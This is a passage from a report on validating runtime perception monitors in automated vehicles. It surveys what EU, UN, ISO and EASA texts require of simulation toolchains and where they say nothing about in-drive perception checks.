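The guarantee holds only if the scores are independent, so a fleet operator would have to use frames from separate drives instead of consecutive frames. The check could show that scores are higher on the car than on the calibration drives and that the threshold needs review, but it cannot show whether the network makes more errors.

### What official texts require of simulated evidence

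Regulators have written more about simulators than about monitors. In the EU, fully automated vehicles need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026. The regulation provides for criteria to assess a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains, the combined software behind a simulation. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published guidance with an appendix on assessing a toolchain's credibility.

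The regulation's definitions include many of the failures that a perception monitor should catch. The definition of operational safety covers hazards from false or missed detections and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, and that of critical scenarios includes low sun glaring into the cameras. But none of the 35 definitions describes a component that checks perception while the vehicle is driving. The similar-sounding term "in-service monitoring" refers to data collected about the system's safety in the field.

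The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which covers systems such as the lane keeper, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. A newer regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving systems and would require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

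Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a parallel text, has the requirement closest to the design procedure's list of omissions. A June 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. A session report on the same site shows that the text put to the vote that month included the amendment.

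A toolchain that is credible for one purpose can be useless for another. A simulator that predicts stopping distances to within a few per cent may still render fog that hardly changes the monitor's score. A team that uses simulation to support a claim about a monitor should therefore document how well the toolchain reproduces the share of errors caught and the false alarm rate. The table of paired results provides direct evidence of how well it reproduces the share of errors caught.

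Much of the practical detail is still under discussion. In October 2026 the UN working group began planning a second phase that will revisit the provisions on credibility and testing, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. At the same meeting, Japan proposed examining how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Such systems may have no separate perception output for a monitor to check. In November a guidance document on applying the new rules went to the UN's vehicle forum, where GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the session papers. It covers test environments and safety monitoring after deployment. Participants in a May workshop still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility for virtual testing in other vehicle regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. In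 the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on an update of its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on validation methods.

Two further documents deal with machine learning itself. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles during development and operation. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to design systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain. The monitoring EASA asks for is meant to detect unusual conditions, not the network's errors.
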